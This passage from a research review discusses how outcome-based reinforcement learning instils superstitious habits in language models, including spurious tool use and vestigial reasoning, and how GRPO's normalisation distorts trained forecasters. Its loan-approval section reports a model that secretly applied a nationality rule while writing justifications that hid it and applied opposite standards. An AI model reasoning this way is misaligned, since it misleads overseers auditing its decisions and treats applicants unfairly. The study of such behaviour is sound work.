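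Accident doesn't explain that behaviour well either. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds fed by the clock spent more time with their heads in the food opening than on anything else, and this act also coincided with food most often. On Skinner's account it should have grown stronger, but it abruptly disappeared and the birds began to peck at the wall near the opening. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, though it hadn't pecked in any earlier session. Pigeons peck at food, so Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that the approach of food triggered feeding behaviour, although they didn't think this could explain every case. They also cite an experiment by Williams and Williams in which pigeons kept pecking a lit key even though each peck cancelled the food that would have followed.

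Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested both explanations under conditions close to Skinner's. Within the first two sessions, their first four birds developed almost the same routine. They circled away from the hopper after eating, then bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped against the hopper wall until the food returned. None of them pecked the wall, which is a problem for Staddon and Simmelhag's explanation. The similarity between the birds is a bigger problem for Skinner's, because accidental habits should differ from bird to bird. Most of the movements Skinner listed appeared in this shared routine, so he may have mistaken parts of one pattern for separate habits. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular feeding brings out the movements pigeons use to look for food. When they put the hopper in the floor of a large chamber, the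 birds circled it as if foraging on the ground.

Skinner wasn't persuaded, and wrote in a later book, *Upon Further Reflection*, that he had repeated the demonstration many times and that nobody could predict the form of the ritual. The systematic records are better evidence than his recollection, though Timberlake and Lucas accept that their first experiment doesn't rule out that accident played some part.

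### Evidence of a superstition

Researchers agree that the pigeons' rituals were useless, because food came on a timer whatever the birds did, but they disagree about where the rituals came from. An experimenter who calls a habit a superstition therefore has to show both that dropping it would not reduce reward and that the animal learned it because reward happened to follow it.

If coincidence is responsible, learners that start alike should develop different habits, depending on what each was doing when the reward came. If they all develop the same habit, it more likely comes from something they share, such as the instincts of a species or the text on which a model first trained. A more direct test is to pair a chosen behavior with reward and see whether it becomes a habit. Timberlake and Lucas trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then rewarded them at set times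 regardless of what they did. Across all their experiments, they found that rewarding particular movements could change the birds' routine, but only within limits.

A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing if rewards came regardless of its behavior, as food did for Skinner's pigeons, because every attempt would earn the same reward. A model can pick up a superstition only when rewards differ between attempts and the habit happens to correlate with them. This can occur by chance in a small sample of attempts, or because of a pattern in the training data.

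### A tag that sets off a search

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, planted such a pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which a Python interpreter helps. The model could use either tool on any question and earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In each training run, every factual question carried the same irrelevant tag, and no mathematics problem did. The three tags, used in separate runs, were a line that looked like the record number of a web index, the word "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between markers.

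They then gave the trained model the same mathematics problems with and without the tag. Some problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and others from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems not used in training. The table shows how often the model searched the web, in per cent.

| Tag in training | DeepMath, with tag | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with tag | GSM8K, without |
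|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index line | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| Answer markers | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| "REFERENCE" | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points, from a line of text that had nothing to do with the problem.

Two controls show that training on the tag was responsible. The tag's wording is not enough by itself, because adding a tag to the problems raised the untrained model's search rate by at most 0.4 points. Practice with the search tool is not enough either, because a model trained on the same 1,000 questions without tags raised its search rate by at most 1.8 points.

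Yang and colleagues also weakened the pattern by putting the answer-marker tag on some mathematics problems during training. When 80 per cent of the tagged questions were factual, the tag still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70 per cent, it had no effect. They trained each model only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but the habit appeared with all three tags and on both sets of problems.

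### Why the habit formed for only one tool

When Yang and colleagues instead put code-like tags on the mathematics problems, such as the header of a Python notebook, the model did not learn to run Python whenever they appeared. They then swapped the tags, putting code-like tags on factual questions and search-like tags on mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage-point change in unneeded tool use when the tag was present at test time.

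| | On factual questions in training (change in searches on mathematics) | On mathematics in training (change in Python use on factual questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-like tags | +7.7 to +39.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Code-like tags | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

The 5.2 in the last cell overstates the effect of training, because the same tag raised Python use by 4.1 points in a model that had never trained on the tag.

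Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to what the model had learned. During training, its accuracy on separate factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45 and 50. This fits how outcome rewards assign credit. Searching made success on factual questions more likely, and each update made the model more likely to search given everything in the prompt, including the tag. Running Python apparently helped the model little on mathematics, so training did not strengthen a habit of using it that could become associated with a tag.

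They suggest more generally that a model becomes more prone to such shortcuts as it gets better at using a tool. The evidence for this is weaker, because the models always mastered web search and never Python, so some other difference between the two tools could be responsible. Training a model that does learn to use Python, with code-like tags on its mathematics problems, would settle the question.

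The rows also show that the model barely took up the notebook header, even though it was as reliable a sign of a factual question as a web index line. As with the pigeons, the learner's existing tendencies limited which coincidences it would learn from.

### Why a final-answer reward leaves the habit in place

An unneeded search often does no harm, because the model reads the results, ignores them and still solves the problem. With the web index line, it searched on 40.1 per cent of school-level problems and got 83.0 per cent right. Without the line, it hardly searched and got 84.4 per cent right. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 with or without a search, so the reward doesn't discourage unneeded searches.

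Accuracy fell more with the answer markers, from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent on the same problems. But the model searched on only 9.5 per cent of them, so searches can't account for the whole fall, even if every one turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Training would not have corrected the habit even if searching had been harmful on mathematics problems, because it never included a mathematics problem with the tag. Searching helped on the factual questions, so the habit wasn't a superstition there. It became a superstition, or something worse, when the tag prompted the model to search on problems where searching didn't help.

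To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues added a second model, GPT-5 Nano, as a judge of each tool call. The judge saw the question, the tool and what the model had typed into it, and decided whether a competent model could have answered without that tool. Each unneeded call cost 0.5:

reward = 1 for a right answer, or 0 − 0.5 × number of unneeded calls

Necessary calls earned no bonus, which would have given the model a reason to make more of them.

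Suppose all four attempts at a question are correct, but one includes an unneeded search and so gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. GRPO penalises that attempt as heavily as it would the only wrong answer in a group of four.

After training with the penalty, the model searched on at most 0.3 per cent of tagged mathematics problems. Its accuracy on the tagged school-level problems was also 5.6 to 10.2 points higher than that of the models trained without the penalty. But these tests covered only mathematics, where never searching is the best policy. A model that had stopped searching altogether would do equally well, so the penalised model also needs a test on factual questions that it can't answer from memory.

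### Reasoning that outlives its use

A model can also learn useless habits in the reasoning it writes before an answer. Because GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, it reinforces whatever text accompanied a right answer. Some researchers call the result vestigial reasoning, after organs that remain in the body but have lost their function.

*Do models say what they learn?* (2025), a preliminary study, provides an example. Its model, again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read descriptions of loan applicants that gave their age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses, then wrote an analysis and recommended approval or rejection. An undisclosed rule rewarded the model for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model learned the rule after about 150 updates and followed it for 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new applicants.

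Nationality never appeared as a reason in the model's analyses. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 per cent of them, barely up from 42.8 per cent before training, and mostly in a summary of the application. The stated reasons changed to suit the verdict. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, a 65-year-old man spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The analysis described this as a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

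The vestigial account explains this result as follows. Before training, the model already writes favourable analyses for some applicants and unfavourable ones for others, more or less regardless of nationality. When a favourable analysis of a Canadian ends in approval, the reward reinforces both the approval and the text. The network also learns to connect nationality directly with the verdict, which is easy because the rule depends on one word in the prompt. It then no longer needs the analysis to reach the verdict, but the reward does not discourage writing it. An openly stated rule about Canadians would have received the same reward, but the model never wrote one, so the reward could not reinforce it.

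Unlike a pigeon's ritual, a vestigial analysis was probably useful at first. A model tends to approve a loan after writing that the applicant is likely to repay, so early in training a favourable analysis of a Canadian applicant would have helped it produce the rewarded answer.

Further experiments in the same study replaced nationality with other rules, based on gender, age, education, occupation or income. The model learned nearly all of these rules, but they rarely appeared in its output, except for one about income. After training, the model mentioned the relevant attribute more often if using it in the analysis had previously tended to go with right answers, and less often if it had gone with wrong ones. The changes were small, but they were as expected from a method that credits text for the answers it accompanies.

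One perverse rule approved only applicants who spent more than they earned. The trained model discussed income at length, describing each surplus as too small to support a loan and each deficit as too small to matter. A second model that checked the analyses counted them as stating the rule because they gave income as a reason. Only a comparison of several analyses would show that the trained model was applying opposite standards.

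Earlier training may partly explain why the model doesn't mention nationality, since developers teach chat models not to justify decisions by nationality or gender. That explanation is weaker for education and occupation, which are more acceptable reasons for a lending decision.

### Does the text carry the decision?

To test whether the analysis affected the verdict, the experimenters took 1,200 analyses that didn't mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the application, kept the old analysis and had the model give its verdict again. About 85 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same, whereas nearly all of them should have changed if the analysis had been irrelevant.

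That result suggests that the written analysis affects the verdict. But in a follow-up test, the trained loan model had to answer without writing any analysis, and its verdicts still mostly followed the rule. The two results are compatible if the model has two ways to reach the same verdict, one that uses the written analysis and one that doesn't. The analysis can change the verdict, but the model doesn't need it to earn the reward.

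Commenters on the study question how much the 85 per cent figure shows. One objection is that an analysis often ends by saying whether the applicant is likely to repay, so the final recommendation only repeats that verdict. Another is that the model was never trained on an analysis that contradicted the application, so it had no reason to learn to ignore one. On this view, longer or noisier training would make it rely on nationality alone.

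These comments led to two extra tests. When the model could add to the old analysis before deciding, 75 per cent of verdicts stayed the same. When the experimenter deleted the second half of each analysis and let the model write its own ending, only about 37 per cent stayed the same. The text therefore seems to influence the verdict more as it accumulates, and the model can often recover the rule if it can write more.

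### Reasoning the task does not need

The loan rule is unusually simple, so an analysis was unlikely to be necessary. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for the same thing in 40 harder tasks, including word puzzles, geometry and small sudokus. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each task, rewarded only the final answer, and measured the reasoning before and after training.

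Their main measure is the causal importance of reasoning, or CIR. They cut the written reasoning short at each token, make the model answer at once, and record how probable its original answer is. The score compares that probability with the one after the full text:

CIR = average over all cuts of D(probability after the cut text, probability after the full text)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the full text. If it would have given the same probability before writing anything, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 throughout the first half of the text and 0.9 throughout the second, CIR is about 0.27 when D is in bits.

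For a second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), another model tries to work out the answer from the reasoning and the original question, then from the reasoning alone. If its two answers agree, the reasoning is clear enough for a reader to follow without the question.

Training on outcomes lowered CIR in 19 of the 40 tasks and SR in 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 in 18 tasks, so the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote anything. In one extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle kept the required format but replaced its reasoning with "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the instructions.

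Yu and colleagues then trained the models again with instructions to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote reasoning scored about 5 points lower on average than those that answered directly. On tasks where at least one measure was high, they scored about 18 points higher. This is close to a direct test of the definition of a superstition, because removing the habit didn't lower the reward on the first group of tasks. But the reward hadn't created the habit, since the earlier instructions required reasoning in every attempt. Training on the reward just hadn't made that reasoning useful.

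Rewarding outcomes can also produce useful reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained the same model on the hardest problems in a mathematics collection, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11 to 56 per cent. Those problems are hard to solve without intermediate steps, so useful reasoning earned more reward than empty reasoning.

The starting model also matters. For eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been near zero, Yu and colleagues trained the model on a stronger model's reasoning, with the final answers removed, before the usual reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65 after reinforcement learning. With enough examples, accuracy also rose, from about 30 per cent to between 50 and 63 per cent. Reasoning could therefore help on these tasks, but without the added training the model had not produced any useful reasoning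 to reinforce.

### Text that nobody can read

Useless reasoning can still be fluent, as the loan analyses were. Some models have also produced reasoning that people can't follow, which looks like stronger evidence that training leaves useless reasoning in place. An earlier study scored the legibility of several models' reasoning on difficult science questions, with higher scores for less legible text. Its averages, quoted in the comments on *the unintelligibility is ours*, were 4.30 for DeepSeek's R1 and 3.78 for QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family.

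The R1 result has not held up. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the experiment with the same code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell to about 2.3, and no text scored above 5, whereas 29.4 per cent had scored above 7 in the original study. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3 to 28.8 per cent overall and from 78 to 48 per cent on the questions where the original text had been least legible. The most likely explanation is that the first company had set up the model badly. The original study's author found the rerun convincing. He thought the results for QwQ depended less on the host but wasn't confident, so the finding for that model remains open.

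The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 contains stranger language that is harder to dismiss, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". According to the comments on *the unintelligibility is ours*, the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's answers to science questions as in ordinary web text. One researcher who had studied the model attributed the long repetitions to safety training that came after the main reinforcement learning, but said that the meanings of some words had drifted before then. If so, outcome rewards caused only part of the strangeness.

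Shorthand is a more ordinary case. As DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning gets longer, it drops verbs and spaces and abbreviates the names in a puzzle. *the unintelligibility is ours* counted the tokens and found that this saves none, although it looks like a private code invented for that purpose. "Dog" takes one token and "Dg" takes two. A passage that took 92 tokens in shorthand took only 89 with the words written out. The model also occasionally slips into Chinese and uses the wrong character for a sound, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically. These habits probably come from people's hurried notes in the model's training text. Like the pigeons' foraging movements, they were inherited and didn't need to be created by reward.

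### Would a length penalty remove it?

One objection is that even a small length penalty should eliminate text that doesn't increase the reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) supports this objection by proving that when two actions are equally good, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make one of them the only best choice, and the best policy then switches completely. A long and a short analysis that lead to the same verdict are equally good until a length penalty favors the short one.

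Xu's proof is about the best possible policy, which training may not reach. But GRPO amplifies small tie-breakers. Suppose four attempts all give the right answer, and a length penalty reduces their rewards to 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as if the penalty were 100 times as large.

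So a length penalty would probably shorten the loan model's analyses, perhaps to nothing. It may not remove only the useless parts, because it applies to total length and so also discourages text that helped. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a length penalty, but the model still uses abbreviations that take extra tokens. Penalties on written reasoning can also change what a model will write.

### Separating idle text from working text

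Text that makes no sense to a reader may still help the model. The network does another round of computation for each token it writes, and it might use that computation whatever the token is. An experimenter could test this by measuring accuracy when the reasoning is replaced with filler of the same length, and again when it is removed. If accuracy drops only when the reasoning is removed, the model needs the extra computation but not the words. If accuracy doesn't drop in either case, the text isn't contributing to it.

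Deleting the text that a trained model writes before answering may slightly lower its accuracy even if the text wasn't useful, because the model was never trained to answer without it. Retraining without the text, as Yu and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the second model has time to adapt.

A correlation between odd text and wrong answers is weaker evidence than either test, because hard questions may cause both. The original R1 study also pointed out that illegible reasoning might help a model, but less than clear reasoning would. It sampled 100 attempts at each of 100 questions to see whether the more legible attempts were right more often. It found little relationship overall, although the more legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others.

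The easiest objection to check is that people share the strangest transcripts, so a few quotations show only that such text exists. Random samples and word counts show how common it is. One participant in the discussion of o3 guessed that the published examples were about one in a thousand, then withdrew the guess after seeing the counts. But even a common phrase may be useless, so the counts don't replace the experiments that test whether it helps.

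None of these tests shows whether the model learned the habit from reward. To find out, the experimenter needs to compare its text with the untrained model's, preferably using several training runs that differ only in their random seed. A habit that appears in every run but not in the untrained model probably comes from a pattern in the questions or the scoring, as the unneeded searches did. A habit that differs from run to run is more likely to be the kind of accident Skinner had in mind.

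## Forecasting real events

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to forecast real events, using the eventual outcome as the reward. Their experiments test whether a model can learn from late and noisy results.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Most of these groups used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score.

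Suppose that, given everything the forecaster could know, an event has probability p, and the forecast is f. The score is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't, so on average:

expected Brier score = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term comes from chance in the event. It is the same for every forecast, so it makes all scores worse without changing which forecast is best. The first term is zero only when f equals p, so the expected score is best only at that forecast. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper.

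Simpler rewards lack this property. The table compares three ways to score forecasts of an event with a true probability of 70 per cent.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Average reward if it equals the probability placed on the right side | Average reward if it is 1 for being on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
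| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The second reward is highest for a forecast of 1.0. The third is the same for 0.6 and 1.0, but in practice it also favours extreme forecasts, because a model's forecasts vary between attempts, and if they centre on 0.6, some will fall below 0.5.

### One outcome for the whole group

GRPO transforms the reward before the model learns from it, so a proper score isn't enough. All attempts at a question are scored against the same outcome. Extra attempts average out a verifier's independent errors but not the randomness in that outcome, so the model has to learn from many questions.

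Suppose two attempts at the 70 per cent question give forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9, group mean subtracted | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 0.9, also divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

If training subtracts only the mean reward, the forecast of 0.9 usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, so on average training discourages it. Dividing by the standard deviation as well makes the gain and the loss equal in size. Because the gain is more frequent, training then favours 0.9, although it is the worse forecast. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the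 rewards.

The same thing happens in larger groups once their forecasts lie close together. Near a forecast f, a slightly higher forecast improves the reward at a rate of 2(1 − f) if the event happens and worsens it at a rate of 2f if it doesn't. Without the division, the average push is:

2p(1 − f) − 2(1 − p)f = 2(p − f)

This pushes forecasts up when they are below p and down when they are above it, so they settle at the true probability. But the spread of rewards within the group is proportional to the same 2(1 − f) or 2f. Dividing by that spread cancels it, and the average push becomes proportional to:

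p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The formula no longer contains the forecast, so training pushes forecasts for a 70 per cent event upwards whatever their current value. They climb to the highest value the model can give. Forecasts for a 30 per cent event fall to the lowest.

The problem grows during training. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, calculated that the division causes almost no bias while a model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the rewards vary equally whichever way the event turns out. The bias appears as the forecasts gather near one value and strengthens as they become more extreme.

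With pass-or-fail rewards, the division only changes how much weight a problem gets, but in forecasting it also changes how much weight one possible outcome gets relative to the other.

### What the division does in practice

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions whose probabilities they had set. With the division, forecasts went to 0.01 or 0.99, the most extreme values allowed, but without it they closely matched the true probabilities.

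Qwen3-4B was then trained on results from real experiments to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. The ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't.

| | Calibration error | Ranking score | On the right side of 50% |
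|---|---|---|---|
| With the division | 0.29 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Without it | 0.04 | 0.72 | 68% |

A developer who tracked only how often the model was on the right side would have missed almost all of the damage. The reward on separate questions began to fall early, so a developer watching it would have noticed the damage. Bereket and Leskovec kept training the model to see where its forecasts would end up.

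*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison on real events, training GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, to search a news archive and forecast questions from Polymarket, a betting site. Many of the questions have several possible answers, and the paper's Brier score adds up the errors on all of them, so it runs from 0 to 2. The untrained model scored 0.731. Training with the Brier reward and no division improved this to 0.673 after 39 steps, but training with the division worsened it to 0.763. With a log-score reward, the model scored 0.687 without the division and 0.779 with it. Unusable answers explain part of the harm in the first comparison, but both runs in the second had few of them. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either comparison. In theory, the division can flatten forecasts instead of sharpening them when a question has more than two answers,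 but in these runs it made them too extreme.

The division also made forecasts more extreme in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), with a smaller effect on the overall score. With the division, 39.3 per cent of forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent without it. The Brier score was 0.210 with the division and 0.206 without it. The paper's best model used another method, ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from each reward and doesn't divide.

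*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) later left the division out, and so did the forecasting company Mantic in the work it describes in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

It is less clear which version of GRPO two other studies used. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite the original GRPO in *FutureWorld* and mention no change to it. Their software builds on verl, a training library that applies the division by default, so they probably kept it. Calibration still improved, perhaps because they trained for only eight days, on roughly 2,600 questions with known results. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) say in *Do Your Own Research* that they used GRPO, but not whether they kept the division.

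### Better calibrated or better informed?

A Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and discriminates well if they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

Suppose three people forecast 100 events, 30 of which happen. The second and third forecasters can both sort the events into a more likely half, in which 25 happen, and a less likely half, in which 5 happen.

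| Forecaster | Forecast for likelier half | Forecast for other half | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, can't tell events apart | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Calibrated, can tell them apart | 50% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Overconfident, can tell them apart | 90% | 10% | 0.25 |

The third forecaster knows as much as the second but scores worse than the first, who knows only how common the events are. Training that lowered the 90 per cent forecasts to 50 per cent would improve the score by 0.08 without teaching the forecaster anything about which events were more likely.

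Much of the progress in these studies seems to be of this kind. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 that a program had generated. They compared it with OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, and with Polymarket's prices at the time of each forecast.

| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.214 | 0.118 |
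| Trained model, average of seven forecasts | 0.193 | 0.042 |
| o1 | 0.197 | 0.090 |
| Polymarket price | 0.162 | 0.043 |

The trained model was as well calibrated as the market, so the market's lead of 0.031 must come almost entirely from better discrimination between events that happened and events that didn't. o1 probably discriminated at least as well as the trained model, since it got nearly the same Brier score with twice the calibration error. The extra 100,000 questions made no significant difference to the trained model's single forecasts.

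*Future-as-Label* reports larger gains. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211. However, the untrained model was barely better than forecasting 50 per cent every time, which scores 0.25. A model can easily improve on that by learning that most events people ask about don't happen. In one Metaculus tournament in early 2025, by Mantic's figures, only 18.8 per cent of comparable questions resolved as "yes". Forecasting 18.8 per cent for every question in that tournament would have scored about 0.15. *Future-as-Label* doesn't give the share of "yes" results in its own test, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from learning to forecast lower probabilities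 overall.

Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions, with research that other agents had gathered beforehand. Forecasts were scored on a scale where always saying 50 per cent gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. Always forecasting the base rate, 18.8 per cent, scored 22.3. The untrained model scored 38.6 and the trained one 45.8, slightly more than the best general models of the time. Both versions therefore used information beyond the base rate, though the 7-point gain from training could still be mostly better calibration. Without the research, training added only 3 points.

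Ye and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gain came from finding evidence and how much came from using it. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then had each model forecast from each collection without searching further.

| Who made the forecast | Articles found by untrained model | Articles found by trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.702 | 0.686 |
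| Trained model | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06. The improvement in searching seems real, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra also forecast slightly better when given the articles the trained model found. But more than half of the 0.06 may not come from better use of evidence, because the trained model still beat the untrained one by 0.035 when neither had articles.

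### A model that searched less

Afifi and colleagues also let the model do its own research during training. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. On 265 later questions, the model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Across three versions of the experiment, calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent. The model also learned to submit a forecast almost every time, up from 79 per cent of the time.

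Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as better discipline. Part of the drop may just be the agent no longer trying to exceed its limit of three searches, since an average of 3.8 attempts means that the untrained model often kept trying after it had run out. Searching less isn't always a good sign. Ye and colleagues found that a model trained on ready-made articles used 8.3 tool calls per forecast when it had to do its own research, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. They attribute its small gains partly to having less evidence.

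The claim that this small model beat every leading model tested is weak. It scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, but always forecasting 50 per cent would have scored better, at 0.25. Never answering would also have scored 0.25, because the evaluation counted a missing forecast as 50 per cent. The market's forecasts scored 0.189. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues excluded questions whose market forecasts were nearly certain, but the result is still stronger evidence of better calibration than of useful foresight.

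The lead over Opus is also too small to mean much. Over 265 questions, 0.002 adds up to 0.53. Changing a single forecast from 50 to 90 per cent on an event that didn't happen would add 0.56.

### Leaks from the future

Except for FutureWorld, these projects trained on events that had already happened, so the model might find the answer instead of forecasting it. Choosing events from after the model's original training removes one source of leaks, but search results can still reveal the outcome, for example through an old web page that was later updated or an undated article.

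Afifi and colleagues blocked betting sites, removed search results dated after the forecast, and had a second model check the rest. Ye and colleagues searched a stored archive instead of the live web and dropped cases in which the articles revealed the answer. Training can also leak answers. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions taught it what had happened instead of how to forecast.

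Mantic's test questions come from the second quarter of 2025, but its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025. The research supplied with a training question from November 2025 could therefore have described how events in May turned out. This may not have mattered much, because reinforcement learning on a probability is an inefficient way to memorise news, but testing on questions later than all the training data would have ruled out the problem.

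FutureWorld avoids leaks by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. However, it lets agents visit betting sites, so they may have partly learned to look up the odds. That would often work, since all the models scored close to the market, between 0.186 and 0.215, when Afifi and colleagues showed them market prices. But it wouldn't help with questions nobody is betting on. Blocking the sites during a test would show how well the agents forecast without them.

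*Curating the Future* reports that training on questions generated from daily news lowered performance at first and helped only after the questions were carefully selected. In *Future-as-Label*, a second language model with access to later news decided how each question had turned out. This model never saw the forecasts, so the trained model couldn't learn to influence it, and the second model's mistakes should behave mostly like random noise.

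### Trading profits and interested authors

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues also simulated bets on Polymarket. When the model's forecast was above the market price, it bought one share that would pay $1 if the event happened, and when the forecast was below, it bet against the event. Each bet cost an extra cent for fees. The paper's summary reports a profit of $127, against $92 for o1, while its results section reports $52 on an outlay of $433 over 1,265 questions, a return of about 12 per cent.

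A forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall can still make money if its forecasts add information on some questions. Nearly all the model's simulated profit came from questions that the market put between 40 and 60 per cent, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the market was confident, the model did no better than chance. The simulation used the last quoted price, which may be out of date when few people are trading, and real sellers might have asked for more.

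Several of these researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Three of the five people who wrote the 2025 trading study, and all four who wrote *Future-as-Label*, work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the training questions. Mantic builds forecasting systems, and its post appears on the site of Thinking Machines, whose training service it used. Afifi and colleagues work at Future Principle and received computing credits from the company whose training service they used. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, and some of the groups have released their data. But the clearest evidence about the division comes from Bereket and Leskovec at Stanford, and from Ye and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Amazon, who tested it under controlled conditions.

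### A late result after a short task

Most of these studies use events that are already over, so the training program can score a forecast as soon as the model makes it. In FutureWorld, the reward comes a day later. At eight in the evening, its agents forecast up to 500 events due by the next day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. The following evening, the software collects the results, attaches rewards to the stored attempts and updates the model. Over five days of observation, about 36 per cent of questions had no result by that evening, and Han and colleagues discarded them. If events with late results differ from those with results on time, the model learns from a skewed sample.

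Longer waits would make data scarcer, but the software could still match each reward to its forecast. To learn more from each outcome, Ye and colleagues had the model forecast the same event on several dates, using only the news available on each date, and scored every forecast against the one outcome. This improved the Brier score to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when the model trained on a single date per event. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

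A forecast's result may take months, but the agent can affect its score only through the few actions it takes before submitting. Afifi's trained agent makes two or three searches before it forecasts, and the untrained agent of Ye and colleagues makes about a dozen tool calls. By contrast, the coding agents discussed earlier averaged about 64 turns, any of which could have decided the result.

In an experiment that came closer to a long task, Ye and colleagues let the model keep a notebook from one forecast date to the next, so a note made in March could help or harm a forecast in April. But each date's reward applied only to that date's work, so the March note got no credit for April's forecast. The model scored 0.630 with the notebook, slightly worse than without it. Ye and colleagues suggest the missing credit as a plausible reason and leave assigning credit across dates to future work.

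Forecasting is also easier to learn from because the forecast doesn't normally change the event. An election has the same winner whether the model gave the winner a 30 or an 80 per cent chance, so once the result is known, a program can score every possible forecast, including those the model never made. The waiter and the factory manager saw only results that their own choices had shaped, and the same is true of a coding agent. Once it has rewritten a function, the final test result doesn't show what would have happened if it had left the function alone.

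## Feedback on steps instead of results

A good programmer could judge the rewritten function without waiting for the tests. Feedback on steps comes early and concerns one action at a time, so it addresses two problems with outcome rewards, which arrive late and also depend on the actions taken in between. But each score is an opinion about a step and may be wrong.

### Information about the task and about oneself

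In the cue-learning experiments, people often learned more from cognitive feedback than from the right answers. Cognitive feedback has several parts, and in 1989 Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the research in *Psychological Bulletin* to see which parts helped. Task information describes how the cues relate to the answer, cognitive information describes how the person has been using the cues, and functional validity information describes how well the person's view of the task matches the task.

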